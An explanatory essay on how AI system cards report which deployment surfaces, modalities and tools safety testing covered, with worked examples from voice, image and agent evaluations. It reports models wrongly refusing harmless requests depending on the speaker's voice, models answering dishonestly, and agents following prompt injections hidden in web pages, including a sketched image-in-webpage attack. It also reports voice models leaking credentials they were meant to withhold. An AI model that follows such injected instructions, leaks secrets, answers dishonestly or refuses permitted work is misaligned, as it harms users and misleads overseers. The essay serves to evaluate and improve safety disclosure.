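# Disclosing which modalities, tools and deployment surfaces safety testing covered

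## What a deployment surface is and how safety reports describe testing

A deployment surface is any route through which people can use a released AI model, such as a chat app, a voice mode, a browser agent, a programming interface for other companies' software or a service for training customized copies. Developers test their models for safety and publish the results, usually in a document called a system card. A model is often available on several surfaces, and a test on one may reveal little about the others. Anyone who writes or judges a system card therefore needs to keep track of exactly what the developer tested.

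### The model and the product around it

Suppose someone asks a model in a chat window whether they can take ibuprofen with their blood pressure tablets. The model writes a paragraph, which they can reread. The next day they ask the same model by voice in the street, where it has to make out their words over traffic and they hear the answer only once. On the third day they tell it to order the ibuprofen, and it opens a browser, reads a pharmacy's website and clicks through to the checkout. Strangers wrote the pages it reads there, and a mistake can result in an unwanted purchase rather than just a bad answer.

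The model can be identical on all three days while nearly everything around it changes. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, distinguish a model from a system: GPT-5 is a model, while ChatGPT is a system that combines several models with a chat interface, content processing, web access and links to other applications. Sidhpurwala, Fox and colleagues (2025), in *Blueprints of Trust*, compare the model to an engine and the system to a car. The comparison also applies to safety testing, since running an engine on a bench is a real test of part of the car but doesn't test the brakes.

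A modality is a kind of input or output (text, speech, image or video). An access route is how a user reaches the model, such as the consumer app or the developer API (application programming interface), through which other companies' programs send the model requests. Modality and access route vary independently. For example, OpenAI describes watermarking one modality, speech, across two access routes, ChatGPT Voice and its API, in a July 2026 update to its launch post, *Introducing GPT‑Live* (2026).

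A system prompt is standing instructions that the model receives before the user's messages. Tools are functions the model can call, such as web search, a browser or a program that runs code. The harness, which Bengio and colleagues call scaffolding, is the software that gives a model tools, memory and instructions so that it can act as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps with little supervision. Safeguards are protections outside the model, such as classifiers, which are programs that check inputs, outputs or tool calls for forbidden material.

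Safeguards often apply to only one way of reaching a model. OpenAI's *DALL·E 3 System Card*, for an image generator, lists ChatGPT's refusals to write certain image prompts as one layer of protection. That layer would not apply to anyone who reached the image generator without going through ChatGPT. A test result therefore means little without the configuration tested: the exact model version, system prompt, tools, reasoning setting (how much computation the model uses to work on a problem before it answers) and safeguards in force.

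### Refusal rates and attack success rates

Safety tests tend to end in a percentage, and two percentages turn up constantly.

The refusal rate is the share of requests that the model declines. A high rate is a defect when the requests are harmless. Suppose testers send a chat app 200 requests for help with something harmful. The model declines 150, gives a harmless reply to 36, such as a helpline number, and answers the other 14 with content the developer's policy forbids. The refusal rate is 150/200, or 75%. If the testers instead count every reply that kept to the policy, the score is 186/200, or 93%. OpenAI uses this more lenient measure in its December 2025 card for GPT-5.2, under the name "not_unsafe". It also warns there that it built the test around cases its existing models handled imperfectly, so the error rates do not represent ordinary traffic.

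The attack success rate is the share of attacks that work. One common attack on agents is prompt injection, a malicious instruction hidden in material the agent reads, such as a web page or an email. Suppose testers build 20 web pages with hidden instructions and send a browser agent to each page 10 times. The agent follows the hidden instruction on 12 of the 200 visits, so the attack success rate is 6%. Those 12 visits were to 8 different pages, so if each page counts as one scenario, the attack worked at least once in 8 of 20 scenarios, or 40%. Both figures are correct, but a reader can't work out one from the other, so a developer has to state whether the rate counts attempts or scenarios.

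### From model cards to system cards

This kind of document began with a proposal for a short record. *Model Cards for Model Reporting* (Mitchell, Wu and colleagues, 2018), presented at a conference in January 2019, proposed that every released model come with one or two pages giving its version, date and intended uses, and breaking down its performance by any factors that might affect it. These included groups of people, as well as "instrumentation", such as the camera that took a picture, and "environment", such as the lighting.

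Mitchell and colleagues also asked developers to list the factors that matter, list the ones they tested, and explain any difference between the two lists. Their sample card, for a program that detects smiles in photographs, lists race, skin type, camera, lens, lighting and humidity as possibly relevant. It reports results only for age and gender, with the explanation that public collections of smiling faces had no labels for the rest. The example contains most of what a good disclosure about deployment surfaces needs, although the smile detector had no significant deployment surfaces to report.

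Model cards were a poor fit for products that combine many models. Meta's *System Cards, a new resource for understanding how AI systems work* (2022) gave the example of image classifiers, which the company might use in one product to flag harmful content and in another to recommend posts. A card about the classifier alone would not show that difference. Meta's solution was the system card, which *System-Level Transparency of Machine Learning* (Alsallakh, Cheema and colleagues, 2022) describes as an overview of a system's components, how they interact and how the system uses data. The first one covered how Instagram ranks posts in its feed. Meta expected such cards to go out of date and suggested time stamps as a partial fix.

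OpenAI then applied the name to language models. The system card in its *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) credits both earlier formats in a footnote, and often covers use policies, access controls and monitoring as well as the model. It compares an early version of GPT-4 with the launch version, which had more safety training. It explicitly excludes image capabilities and custom fine-tuning, in which a customer trains the model further on their own data. The main report shows GPT-4 explaining a photograph of a man ironing clothes on the roof of a moving taxi, but the document contains no safety results for image interpretation.

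Separate cards for individual products have since become more common. In late 2026 OpenAI's *Deployment safety* page listed cards for voice models, an image generator, a cybersecurity model and a classifier, along with addenda and updates to older cards. Sidhpurwala and colleagues note that Microsoft publishes "Transparency Notes" for its Copilot products while Google favors model cards, and that no standard format exists. A product-specific card can cover tests that suit the product, but a reader who starts from a model may have to combine information from several documents, some of which rely on earlier ones. For instance, OpenAI's *ChatGPT Images 2.0 System Card* (2026) describes the product's core safeguards as having the same foundations as those of version 1.5.

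AI test results are generally poorly documented, according to Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) in *Evaluation Cards*. They collected about 100,000 published results covering 5,816 models and found that 96.5% lacked at least one basic detail needed to reproduce the test, such as the settings used to generate the answers. Their collection covers benchmarks of every kind, so the figure doesn't measure how often safety reports leave out a deployment surface. It does suggest that readers should not expect to find the missing details elsewhere.

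### Four statements about a surface

For any given surface and risk, a published report leaves the reader in one of four positions:

1. The developer tested that surface (a direct test).
2. The developer offers a result from another surface as evidence about this one (a carried-over result).
3. The developer argues that the surface or risk needs no test (a reasoned exemption).
4. The report contains nothing on the matter.

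A single card can mix the four categories, so it makes no sense to sort whole cards into them. OpenAI's *GPT-Live System Card* (2026), which covers the voice models behind ChatGPT Voice, is an example. In one clearly direct test, OpenAI generated difficult prompts from its safety policies, converted them to speech and fed them to the models as audio. The description of another test, which used recordings from users who had agreed to share them, is less clear. OpenAI transcribed the audio, generated the model's response and graded it, which leaves open whether the model received the recording or the transcript.

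Even a direct test may leave out part of the product. OpenAI also had red teamers, people who attack a system to find its weaknesses, test GPT-Live without system-level protections. This is a sensible way to find out what the safety training does by itself, but the findings concern the model alone. ChatGPT Voice users always get the model with live checks that can interrupt a reply or end the call.

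Applying one surface's test results to another requires some reason to think the two behave alike, and they often don't. In its April 2026 card for GPT-5.5, OpenAI generally treats that model's safety results as "strong proxies" for GPT-5.5 Pro, because Pro is the same underlying model with a setting that uses extra computation in parallel. The company tested Pro separately where it judged that the setting could materially change the risk or the safeguards required. This is decent practice because the reader learns what the assumption is and where the company was unwilling to rely on it.

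The GPT-Live card also gives a reason for an exemption. OpenAI did not run its tests for "AI Self-Improvement", one of the dangerous capabilities it tracks, arguing that the voice models are less capable than GPT-5.5 Thinking on several intelligence evaluations. Readers can examine this argument, starting with OpenAI's test results for GPT-5.5 Thinking, though some will find it weak. The scope note in the GPT-4 card is less informative because it marks images and fine-tuning as excluded without any argument about whether they are safe, but it is still much better than not disclosing the exclusions.

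Readers can easily miss what a safety report leaves out. OpenAI's *GPT-5.4 Thinking System Card* (2026) does not cover GPT-5.4 Pro, but someone who searches for a GPT-5.4 safety report will find it and may well assume that it applies to both. Outsiders can't tell whether OpenAI tested Pro without publishing the results, thought the results for Thinking were good enough for Pro (roughly the position it stated for GPT-5.5 the following month), or did not test Pro at all.

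### Before or after release

Whichever statement a developer makes, there is a separate question about timing: did the test come before people could use the surface, or after?

Testing done before a launch doesn't always cover the version that is released. OpenAI began recruiting outside experts to probe GPT-4 in August 2022, but they had early versions and versions with unfinished protections. OpenAI ran its internal adversarial testing of the launch version on March 10, 2023. Tests of a new product can also draw on people's use of an earlier one. The user recordings in the GPT-Live tests came from people already talking to ChatGPT, and OpenAI picked cases that the models behind the older Advanced Voice Mode had handled imperfectly.

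The date of an update to a system card doesn't show whether the developer ran new tests, because the update may only describe an old test more clearly. OpenAI updated the GPT-5.5 card on April 24, 2026 to add information about safeguards in the API. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) came out on September 3, and its change log has entries from September 9, one of which clarifies which alignment tests the company constructed after training.

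Readers need to know both whether a surface was tested directly and when, because either fact can mislead without the other. Suppose a browser agent's card reports a 2% attack success rate from a direct test. If the test came before launch, the developer had that number when it decided to release the agent. If it came two months later, people had been giving the agent access to their email and shopping accounts before anyone had measured how easily a web page could hijack it. Now suppose the developer truthfully says it finished safety testing before launch, but it tested only the chat window and applied the result to the browser agent without trying the attack there.

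## Listing every surface that was released

No one can judge whether a developer tested enough surfaces without a list of the ones it released. This information is often scattered, so an outsider has to compile the list from launch posts, documentation and other companies' websites. A system card's author should do the same, even if they can ask colleagues, because a large company can easily lose track of a beta feature or a partner's product.

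### What to record

For each surface, the inventory should give:

- input and output modalities
- tools
- harness
- context length, meaning how much material the model can take in at once, counted in tokens (word fragments)
- whether customers can fine-tune the model
- access tier, meaning who may use it, such as free users, subscribers or approved organizations
- access route
- whether one agent does the work or several

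Each entry needs to describe the surface, not just the model. xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) lists text and images as inputs and only text as output, but adds that on grok.com and x.com the model has tools that generate images and analyze videos. An entry that listed only the model's modalities would omit the images that users can get on those sites.

It also helps to write "not stated" instead of leaving a cell blank or guessing "no". A feature's absence from a documentation page is weak evidence that nobody can use it.

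### An inventory for Claude Fable 5.2

Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November 2026, is a good model to practice on because it reaches people by many routes. The launch post, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), is the natural place to start because it gives Anthropic's own account of what is new. It covers two products built on one underlying model. Fable has strong cybersecurity and biology safeguards, and organizations working in those fields can apply for Mythos, so there are at least two access tiers with different safeguards.

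The launch post describes Fable as available to "all users", but the product page, Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*, lists only the Pro, Max, Ultra, Team and Enterprise plans, not the free one. Because launch posts can be loose about details, the product page's list is the safer entry until someone checks with a free account.

The product page also describes a difference in safeguards between the apps and the API. In most Claude apps, an older model, Opus 4.8, answers requests flagged by the cybersecurity safeguards, and Opus 5 answers flagged biology requests. API customers have to set up this fallback themselves. A tester who asks the app about a virus may therefore be grading Opus 5, and may get a different result by asking the same question through the API.

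API documentation comes next because it has the specifications. Anthropic's *Models overview* lists text and images as inputs, text as output, a context window of 1 million tokens and a maximum output of 128,000 tokens. It also says developers can query the API to check whether a model accepts web search and code execution, which is more reliable than marketing pages. However, the query doesn't cover every tool. For example, it omits web fetch, which retrieves a given page.

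An inventory of surfaces from the last version may be out of date. Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.1*, the model page for the September release, lists five platforms. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* list six for Fable 5.2, because in October the company opened a second route through Google Cloud, one it manages itself.

Release notes are also useful for finding small differences between routes. Fable 5.2 can operate a computer with a set of tools that Anthropic introduced in August. Requests that use the previous version fail everywhere except on Amazon Bedrock, Amazon's service for running AI models, so a prompt injection test with the new tools does not directly test what some Bedrock customers are using. The notes also describe a beta feature that lets other Claude models use Fable 5.2 as an "advisor", so Fable can influence an agent that nominally runs on another model.

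Sometimes the pages conflict. In its release notes for November 9, Anthropic announced a faster mode on the Claude API, but the product page also lists it for Google Cloud, Microsoft Foundry and Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent. Anthropic may have added the others after launch. The inventory should record both statements and the date someone read them.

Help pages cover the consumer and office products. Anthropic's *Release notes* for the Claude apps describe Cowork (which carries out longer tasks), a Chrome extension, add-ins for Excel and PowerPoint, an agent that people can tag in Slack, and Claude Duet, a proactive agent in research preview. On November 12, three days after Fable 5.2 came out, the notes added Claude Meetings, which joins Google Meet calls to take notes and answer questions. The notes have no entry for Fable 5.2 and don't specify which of these products run it. This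 is the largest gap in the inventory because several of these products can act on a user's behalf.

Announcements about security or privacy can fill in a few gaps. By default, Anthropic keeps Fable users' data for 30 days for safety monitoring. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) describes a replacement that stores the data in the customer's own cloud, and names seven products and routes that will support it, including Claude Code and Claude Enterprise. According to Anthropic's product page, eligible customers can use Fable 5.2 with no data retention until the replacement is ready. Someone who sorted users only into Fable and Mythos would miss this additional safeguard setting.

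Cloud partners and other companies also sell access, and their listings can vary by region. AWS's *Claude Fable 5.1*, which covers the previous version, refers customers of Amazon's European Sovereign Cloud to a separate guide for the differences. Microsoft's *Available today* (2026) announced on November 11 that Fable 5.2 was rolling out in Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio. Neither product appears in Anthropic's November 9 release notes or on its product page.

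Put together, the inventory looks like this:

| Axis | Released with Fable 5.2 | Not stated |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Modalities | Text and images in, text out | Whether Claude Meetings runs Fable, and how it handles speech |
| Tools | Tool use, including computer use | Which tools each app provides |
| Harness | Claude apps, Claude Code, customers' own software, Microsoft's Copilot products | Whether Cowork, Chrome, Slack, Duet and the Office add-ins run Fable |
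| Context length | 1 million tokens | Whether the apps allow the full length |
| Fine-tuning | None listed | Whether any route offers it |
| Access tier | Five paid plans and API customers; Mythos for verified organizations | Whether free users have any access |
| Access route | Claude apps, Claude API, two routes through Amazon, two through Google, Microsoft Foundry | Which regions have each route |
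| Agents | One, or a lead agent with subagents (over a thousand in Anthropic's testing) | How many subagents each surface allows |

The right-hand column lists questions for Anthropic and does not show that the company failed to test anything. The inventory needs a date because surfaces added later will make it incomplete.

### Why nobody can test every combination

A product simpler than Fable might accept three kinds of input (text, images and speech) and have four tool settings (none, web search, code execution and browser control). People might use it with short, medium or long contexts, through an app or an API, and with safeguards on or off. That makes 3 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 2 = 144 configurations.

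A large developer could probably run one automated benchmark on all 144 configurations, but it could hardly ask experts to spend a week attacking each one. Real products have many more configurations. Replacing the two access routes with Fable's six API and cloud routes would bring the total to 432. API customers also write their own system prompts and connect their own tools, so no list could cover every configuration.

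Software engineers have a partial solution, called pairwise testing. They assume that most faults appear when one or two particular settings are present, whatever the others are. Instead of testing every full combination, they choose a small set of tests in which every pair of settings occurs together at least once. For the imaginary product, 12 tests are enough:

| Test | Tools | Input | Context | Route | Safeguards |
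| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | None | Text | Short | App | On |
| 2 | None | Speech | Medium | API | Off |
| 3 | None | Images | Long | App | Off |
| 4 | Search | Text | Medium | API | On |
| 5 | Search | Speech | Long | App | On |
| 6 | Search | Images | Short | API | Off |
| 7 | Code | Text | Long | API | Off |
| 8 | Code | Speech | Short | App | Off |
| 9 | Code | Images | Medium | App | On |
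| 10 | Browser | Text | Short | App | Off |
| 11 | Browser | Speech | Long | API | On |
| 12 | Browser | Images | Medium | API | On |

The table covers all 77 possible pairs. For example, speech and long context occur together in tests 5 and 11, and browser control occurs with safeguards off in test 10. No smaller set of tests would cover them all, because four tool sets and three inputs make 12 pairs, and each test can include only one of those 12.

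The design can miss failures that need three settings at once. Suppose an attacker hides an instruction in a picture on a web page, and the attack works only if the agent can see images, controls a browser and runs without safeguards. Test 12 has images and a browser, but the safeguards are on. Test 10 has a browser with safeguards off, but only text. Tests 3 and 6 have images with safeguards off, but no browser. All 12 tests could pass even if the attack worked every time with all three settings combined.

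No set of 12 tests could cover every combination of three settings. The product has 208 such combinations and each test covers 10, so 12 tests can cover at most 120. Covering all 208 would take at least 36 tests, one for each combination of tools, input and context.

Safety tests also differ from ordinary software tests in that the same attack may work on one attempt and fail on the next. An attack that works 2% of the time has about a 36% chance of failing 50 times in a row. A developer therefore has to run each of the 12 tests many times, and readers learn little about how thorough the testing was if a report gives only the number of configurations.

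### Choosing tests by risk and usage

Some pairs matter more than others, but pairwise testing treats them all as equally important. An agent that controls a browser while logged in to someone's email can do far more damage than a model describing a holiday photo in a chat window. Three of the tests above also combine the app with safeguards off, a setup nobody outside the company can use if the app always has safeguards.

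The alternative is to spend most of the testing effort where a failure would do the most harm or affect the most people. This seems right for accidents, because if nine in ten users type short questions into the app, bad medical advice there will reach more people than the same fault in a rarely used API setting.

Usage is a much worse guide to deliberate misuse, because someone who wants help with a cyberattack, for example, will look for the surface with the weakest safeguards, even if only a handful of customers use it. New products also have no usage data before launch. And a developer that picks its own tests by judgment can, without any dishonesty, pick the ones it expects to pass.

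A sensible plan would use both methods. The developer could run a quick automated test on the 12 pairwise configurations, then have experts test a few dangerous combinations, including some that need three settings at once. The image attack above would be an obvious candidate. The system card should list the configurations in each group and explain how the developer chose the second group, so that readers can challenge the choice.

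### Grok 4.20's two modes

The Grok 4.20 card names two modes but mostly reports tests of one. xAI explains that the model can run as a single agent or as several, and adds, "Unless stated, we conduct evaluations in single-agent mode." This disclosure is useful because readers might otherwise assume that every result applied to both modes.

The card reports some results for both modes, and these are mostly close, but the modes are not interchangeable on every test. When users tried to talk the model out of its refusals, it broke the rules on 1% of requests in single-agent mode and 2% in multi-agent mode. But on a test of overconfidence, which compares how sure the model is with how often it is right, the error was 0.19 in single-agent mode and 0.26 in multi-agent mode.

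The multi-agent column is blank for three tests, including AgentHarm and AgentDojo. AgentHarm asks agents to carry out malicious tasks such as fraud, and the single agent had a violation rate of 30%. In AgentDojo, prompt injections succeeded against the single agent 33% of the time. The card gives no reason for omitting either multi-agent result. Both single-agent rates are high, so a reader would particularly want to know whether they rise or fall when several agents work together.

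xAI does give a reason for not running the third test, an honesty test called MASK, on the multi-agent mode. The test replaces the system prompt, which interferes with the instructions each subagent needs. That technical obstacle is believable, but it leaves the honesty of the multi-agent mode unmeasured. xAI also ran its tests of dangerous capabilities, such as knowledge useful for biological weapons, only on the single agent.

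xAI's earlier *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025) has fewer gaps of this kind. It gives results with and without reasoning for all its tests of misuse and of tendencies such as dishonesty. The difference was sometimes large. For example, the dishonesty rate was 47% with reasoning and 63% without. But it too gives dangerous-capability results for only one mode, with reasoning on.

### Surfaces built by other companies

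When one company makes a model and another builds a product around it, as with Microsoft's Copilot products, it is unclear who should list the product as a surface. Anthropic can't reasonably list every app that uses its API, and it doesn't control what those apps do. In Copilot, Microsoft supplies Fable 5.2 with an organization's files, meetings, chats and business data. Microsoft knows which documents the model can read and which actions it can take, so it is much better placed to test whether a malicious file could hijack the model.

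Leaving everything to the builder makes it hard for anyone to see how widely a model is used. If testers find a fault in the model itself, Anthropic is the company that can fix it for everyone. Since October 2026, companies that resell access have also been able to tell Anthropic which end customer each request is for, so that it can restrict one offender without cutting off the whole company. This information doesn't include the tools or instructions that surround the model.

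The fairest division is probably for the model developer to list every route through which it supplies the model, the major outside products it knows about, and the system prompts and tools its own tests used. The company that builds a product should list and test that product's features. Microsoft's Transparency Notes would be a natural place for that list.

Each company also needs to link to the other's report. Microsoft's announcement refers readers to Anthropic for details of the model, but those who follow the link still need to know who tested the model with a company's files and chats attached. If Anthropic did not, one sentence in its system card would be enough, such as "Other companies offer this model in products that we have not tested, including Copilot Cowork and Copilot Studio."

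## Testing voice and images separately from text

Written safety tests are often a fairly good guide to how a model will handle plainly worded harmful requests made through voice or images, but they can't cover a risk that exists only in the sound of a voice or in what a picture shows. Most developers already have large collections of written tests, so they may be tempted to rely on those results when they add a voice mode or image input.

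### What speech and images add

If an adult asks how to drill holes in a wall with a power drill, a voice assistant can explain, but it should send a young child who asks the same question to a grown-up. The transcript is identical in both cases. *VoxSafeBench* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested voice models on questions like this in a child's voice, after reminding them that the right answer might depend on who was speaking. GPT-4o-Audio, an older OpenAI model, answered every question without adjusting for the child's age. Gemini 3 Pro took the child's age into account 39.5% of the time.

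Lack of knowledge doesn't explain most of these failures. When three text models received the same questions with a written note that the speaker was a child, the safest set of replies took the speaker's age into account 92.5% of the time. Leading voice models could also usually tell a child from an adult when asked directly, but they didn't act on the difference. They handled slurred speech better, with Gemini 3 Pro responding to it in 76.1% of cases. They had the most trouble with emotion. When an angry-sounding speaker asked about a dangerous tool, no model took the anger into account more than 20% of the time.

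The way a person speaks can also make a model refuse harmless requests. In *AOR-Bench* (2026), a test of these refusals, Qwen3-Omni refused 49.8% of requests in a male voice and 41.8% of the same requests in a female voice. Faster speech made Gemini 2.5 refuse more often and MiMo-V2-Omni less often, so a developer can't rely on a correction made for another model.

People also interrupt voice assistants, often in noisy rooms. OpenAI's *GPT-4o System Card* (2024) describes anecdotal evidence that background noise, echoes and interruptions made the model's safety behavior less reliable, but does not report how often this happened.

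A model that handles audio might also identify people from their voices alone or imitate their voices. OpenAI trained GPT-4o to refuse requests to identify speakers, and correct refusals rose from 83% in an early version to 98% in the deployed one. In rare cases during testing, GPT-4o unintentionally replied in an imitation of the user's voice, which a transcript would not have shown. OpenAI added a classifier that cuts off any voice outside an approved set, and it caught every meaningful deviation in the company's internal tests.

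The main difficulty with images is that the meaning can be split between a picture and its caption. Suppose someone uploads a photo of wild mushrooms and asks how long to fry them. Neither the photo nor the question is harmful by itself, but if the mushrooms are death caps, a recipe could kill someone. *Transfer Safety Awareness for Cross-Modal Safety Drift in Multimodal Large Language Models* (2026) describes models that reliably refuse openly harmful text but fail when the risk comes from the picture and the words together.

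### Reading written tests aloud

The easiest way to test a voice model is to convert written prompts to speech. OpenAI did this for GPT-4o in 2024, using a text-to-speech system called Voice Engine to turn its existing written tests into audio. It then ran its usual text grader on transcripts of the model's replies. GPT-4o avoided unsafe answers 95% of the time in text and 93% in audio. On harmless requests, it avoided wrongful refusals 81% of the time in text and 82% in audio.

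This is decent evidence that GPT-4o's refusals carried over to speech when the harm was in the words. It has little to do with the drill question, because a text-to-speech program reads every prompt in whatever voice the tester picks. OpenAI disclosed that synthetic speech might not capture intonation, background noise or people talking over each other, and that mathematics and code convert badly to speech. It also disclosed that transcripts miss sound effects and strange voices in the model's output.

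A tester can fix part of the problem by varying the voices. OpenAI repeated some tests with synthetic speech based on 27 English voice samples from people in many countries, and found no difference in safety behavior between voices. This covers accent to some extent, but a synthetic voice with a Nigerian accent may still sound calmer and clearer than a Nigerian user speaking on a bus.

How much it matters that a test uses synthetic speech depends on the speech system and on what the test measures. *MultiVox* (2025) had ten expert annotators rate how well recordings conveyed an intended cue, such as an emotion, on a five-point scale. Professional actors scored 4.6, while two text-to-speech systems scored 3.1 and 2.4. But when Wang and colleagues replaced synthetic speech with human recordings of the same scripts, their average results moved by only about 3 points. *Hearing is Believing?* (2026),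 a study of whether voice models give in to users who contradict them, also found similar results for synthetic and human speech on 100 mathematics questions. Synthetic speech therefore seems acceptable for most of a test if the developer checks a sample against human recordings.

Quality checks can also remove difficult voices from a test. Wang and colleagues discarded any clip that a transcription program got more than 5% wrong. This removed 9.2% of their African English clips, 6.8% of the Indian English ones, and at most 5.3% of those in any variety of Chinese. The filter is sensible for a controlled experiment because it ensures that the model could make out the words. But a real voice product has no such filter, and the speech it is most likely to misunderstand is probably the kind the researchers discarded.

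Most published audio tests use synthetic voices, probably because real speakers are often reluctant to have their recordings published. For *RedVox*, Savoldi, Papi and colleagues (2026) recruited 52 researchers to read harmful and stereotyped requests aloud in five languages, but only half agreed to have their recordings published. In a survey afterwards, 61.5% were uncomfortable with releasing recordings of themselves saying harmful things, and many felt more responsible for words they spoke than for words they typed.

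### GPT-Live's two voice tests

The GPT-Live card of July 2026 reports results for "production" prompts from users' conversations and "synthetic" prompts made for testing. The table compares GPT-Live-1, the default for paying users, with the model behind the older Advanced Voice Mode (AVM). Higher scores are safer.

| Risk | AVM, production | GPT-Live-1, production | AVM, synthetic | GPT-Live-1, synthetic |
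| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sexual content | 0.96 | 0.97 | 0.76 | 0.97 |
| Illicit behavior | 0.74 | 0.97 | 0.63 | 0.97 |
| Mental health | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.57 | 0.84 |
| Personal data | 0.96 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 0.97 |
| Emotional reliance | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.72 | 0.91 |
| Self-harm | 0.89 | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.98 |
| Hate | Not reported | Not reported | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| Gore | Not reported | Not reported | 0.61 | 0.97 |

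The improvement on illicit behavior is large in both tests. For emotional reliance, where a user comes to depend on the assistant for companionship or support, the score rose from 0.72 to 0.91 on synthetic prompts but fell from 0.88 to 0.82 on production prompts. If OpenAI had published only the synthetic test, readers would have seen a clear success. OpenAI explains that real conversations are often longer and more ambiguous, and that users may keep pushing the model toward an unsafe answer. Emotional reliance seems likely to develop over a long conversation, so the production result probably deserves more weight.

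The company adds that the fall is not statistically significant, meaning chance could plausibly explain it. But the card doesn't give the number of prompts. A six-point drop would be well within the range of chance if each model had answered 100 prompts, and hard to dismiss if each had answered 1,000. Without the number, a reader can't tell whether OpenAI's test was large enough to detect a real decline.

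OpenAI chose difficult prompts for both tests, so none of the scores estimates how often ChatGPT Voice gives unsafe answers in ordinary use. OpenAI also built the production test around the AVM models' weaknesses, which favors GPT-Live, since almost any new model will look good on prompts its predecessor failed, even if it makes just as many mistakes elsewhere. Some of the improvement is surely real, but the size of the gap doesn't reliably show how much safer the product became.

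Free users get a different model, GPT-Live-1 mini, which scored somewhat lower on mental health (0.84 on production prompts and 0.81 on synthetic ones). OpenAI is right to report it separately, because a single "ChatGPT Voice" score would have hidden the difference.

The card doesn't make clear whether the model in the production test received recordings or transcripts. If it received transcripts, the test measured how a voice model responds to text. In that case, no score in the card shows how GPT-Live responds to a real person's speech, because the synthetic test used audio of artificial speech.

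Red teamers covered some of what the automated tests could not, including child-coded voices, impersonation, speaker identification, attempts to infer sensitive traits, and distorted or noisy audio. They started before the model had any safety training and completed two more rounds as OpenAI improved it. OpenAI reports that the model complied with its policies on voice cloning and impersonation from the start, and that the later rounds confirmed its fixes for other problems, but it gives no rates. Earlier voice models did badly with children in VoxSafeBench, so a rate for child-coded voices would have been more useful than more precise figures on hate or gore.

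OpenAI ran the automated tests with delegation on, so GPT-Live could pass harder questions to another model, such as GPT-5.5, as it does when people use the product. But OpenAI designed GPT-Live to delegate to newer models as they come out, so part of the tested system can change while the voice model stays the same. OpenAI also offers developers more control over how their voice agents speak and act, according to *Build more natural voice experiences with GPT‑Live‑1 in the API*. For those agents, the July scores are at best results carried over from a different configuration. OpenAI has since published a separate card for GPT-Live-1.1.

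Other developers' voice results can depend just as much on the choice of test. *Qwen-Audio-3.1-Realtime* (2026), the report on a Chinese voice model, states that the model scored higher than OpenAI's GPT-Realtime-2 in nine of ten risk categories. But when an automatic grader judged whole sessions, 92% of the Qwen model's sessions passed, compared with 96% of GPT-Realtime-2's.

### The same request in text and speech

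To test whether text results carry over to speech, Wang and colleagues made the same requests in both forms, in English and Chinese, to eight versions of six models. The models refused openly harmful requests about as often in speech as in text, and sometimes more often. Gemini 3 Pro refused 82.5% of them in English text and 92.1% in clean audio.

On privacy, however, Gemini 3 Pro did much worse in speech than in text. The researchers asked models to repeat, format or save credentials, such as account numbers and API keys, that the models were supposed to withhold. Gemini 3 Pro leaked them 23.9% of the time in text, 77.7% in clean speech, and 81.2% in speech with more varied voices and some background sound. A developer who had tested only whether the model refused harmful requests could reasonably have concluded that it behaved the same way in text and speech.

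Savoldi and colleagues compared written requests with requests in which a person spoke the harmful part and typed a short follow-up question. Depending on the model, 10% to 44% of replies to the spoken versions were harmful or borderline. Open-weight models, which anyone can download, generally did worse with speech than with text. Attaching a recording of silence or background noise to a written request made most of these models less safe, by up to 20% for Voxtral. Models gave unsafe replies to 5.1% of English requests and 10.0% of requests in the other four languages.

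I doubt the two studies really conflict.

Savoldi and colleagues included many stereotypes, such as claims about which sex is more logical. These are less likely to trigger a refusal than a request for help with a crime. They also tested weaker models and more languages. This evidence and OpenAI's GPT-4o figures support carrying over text results when a strong model receives blunt requests in English. They give much less support for doing so with subtle requests, other languages or private data.

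Both teams had to account for the fact that a voice model may give a harmless answer because it misheard the question, a problem text testers can mostly ignore. GPT-Realtime-2 had the lowest unsafe rate in RedVox, at 1.1%, but another 9.9% of its replies were safe only by accident. Suppose a model misunderstands 40 of 100 spoken requests and gives harmful answers to 12 of the other 60. Its failure rate is 12% of all requests, but 20% of the requests it understood. The 20% figure is the better warning, because the next version will probably understand more requests.

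*Omni-SafetyBench* (Pan, Fu and colleagues, 2025) used the second method. It turned 972 harmful requests into 24 forms each, including text, synthetic speech, images, video and combinations of these, and checked separately whether each model had understood the input. Gemini 3 Pro gave harmful answers to 6.8% of the requests it understood when they came in a single modality. The rate was 19.8% for two modalities and 27.5% when the request combined text, speech and a picture or video. For the older Gemini 2.5 Pro, the rate rose only from 7.3% to 11.3%. The single-modality figures average text with speech, images and video, so they aren't a text-only baseline. The results still show that testing each modality separately can miss a weakness in the combination.

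### Voice modes built on text models

The Claude app has a voice mode, but Anthropic lists only text as output for its current models, so other software must turn Claude's replies into speech. Presumably another program transcribes what the user says. Wang, Savoldi, Pan and their colleagues did not test this voice mode, or any Claude model, in their comparisons.

Text results should carry over better to a product like this than to GPT-Live, because the model receives and produces text. They don't cover the software on either side of the model, though. A transcription program can get the name of a drug wrong. It also normally removes the evidence that the speaker is a child, is drunk or has other people in the room, so the model can't respond to it. The VoxSafeBench results suggest a possible remedy, since text models did well when given a written note about the speaker. A developer that added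 such notes would have to test how often they were right.

A direct test of this kind of voice mode should start with a person speaking into the app and end with the app's audio reply. Anyone, including Anthropic, who reports only the text model's scores should describe them as carried over from text testing and explain how the app handles speech.

### Images as input and output

The vision section of the GPT-6 Astra card, from September 2026, is three sentences and a table. OpenAI gave the model disallowed requests that combined text and images, and measured how often its responses were safe. Astra generally did better than the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. It did worse on hate, but OpenAI judged that decline not statistically significant. The test covers image input only, and the section omits an important detail, which is whether the harm was in the words, the picture or the combination.

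*Do VLMs Share Safety Neurons Across Modalities?* (2026) tested all these arrangements on ten models that accept images. Five of the models refused more than 90% of openly harmful written requests, whatever picture came with them. When the picture was harmful and the question was harmless, nine of the ten refused less than 26% of the time. Not all of those answers were failures, since describing a disturbing photo can be fine. But a vision test made up mostly of harmful written requests with pictures attached largely repeats the text test.

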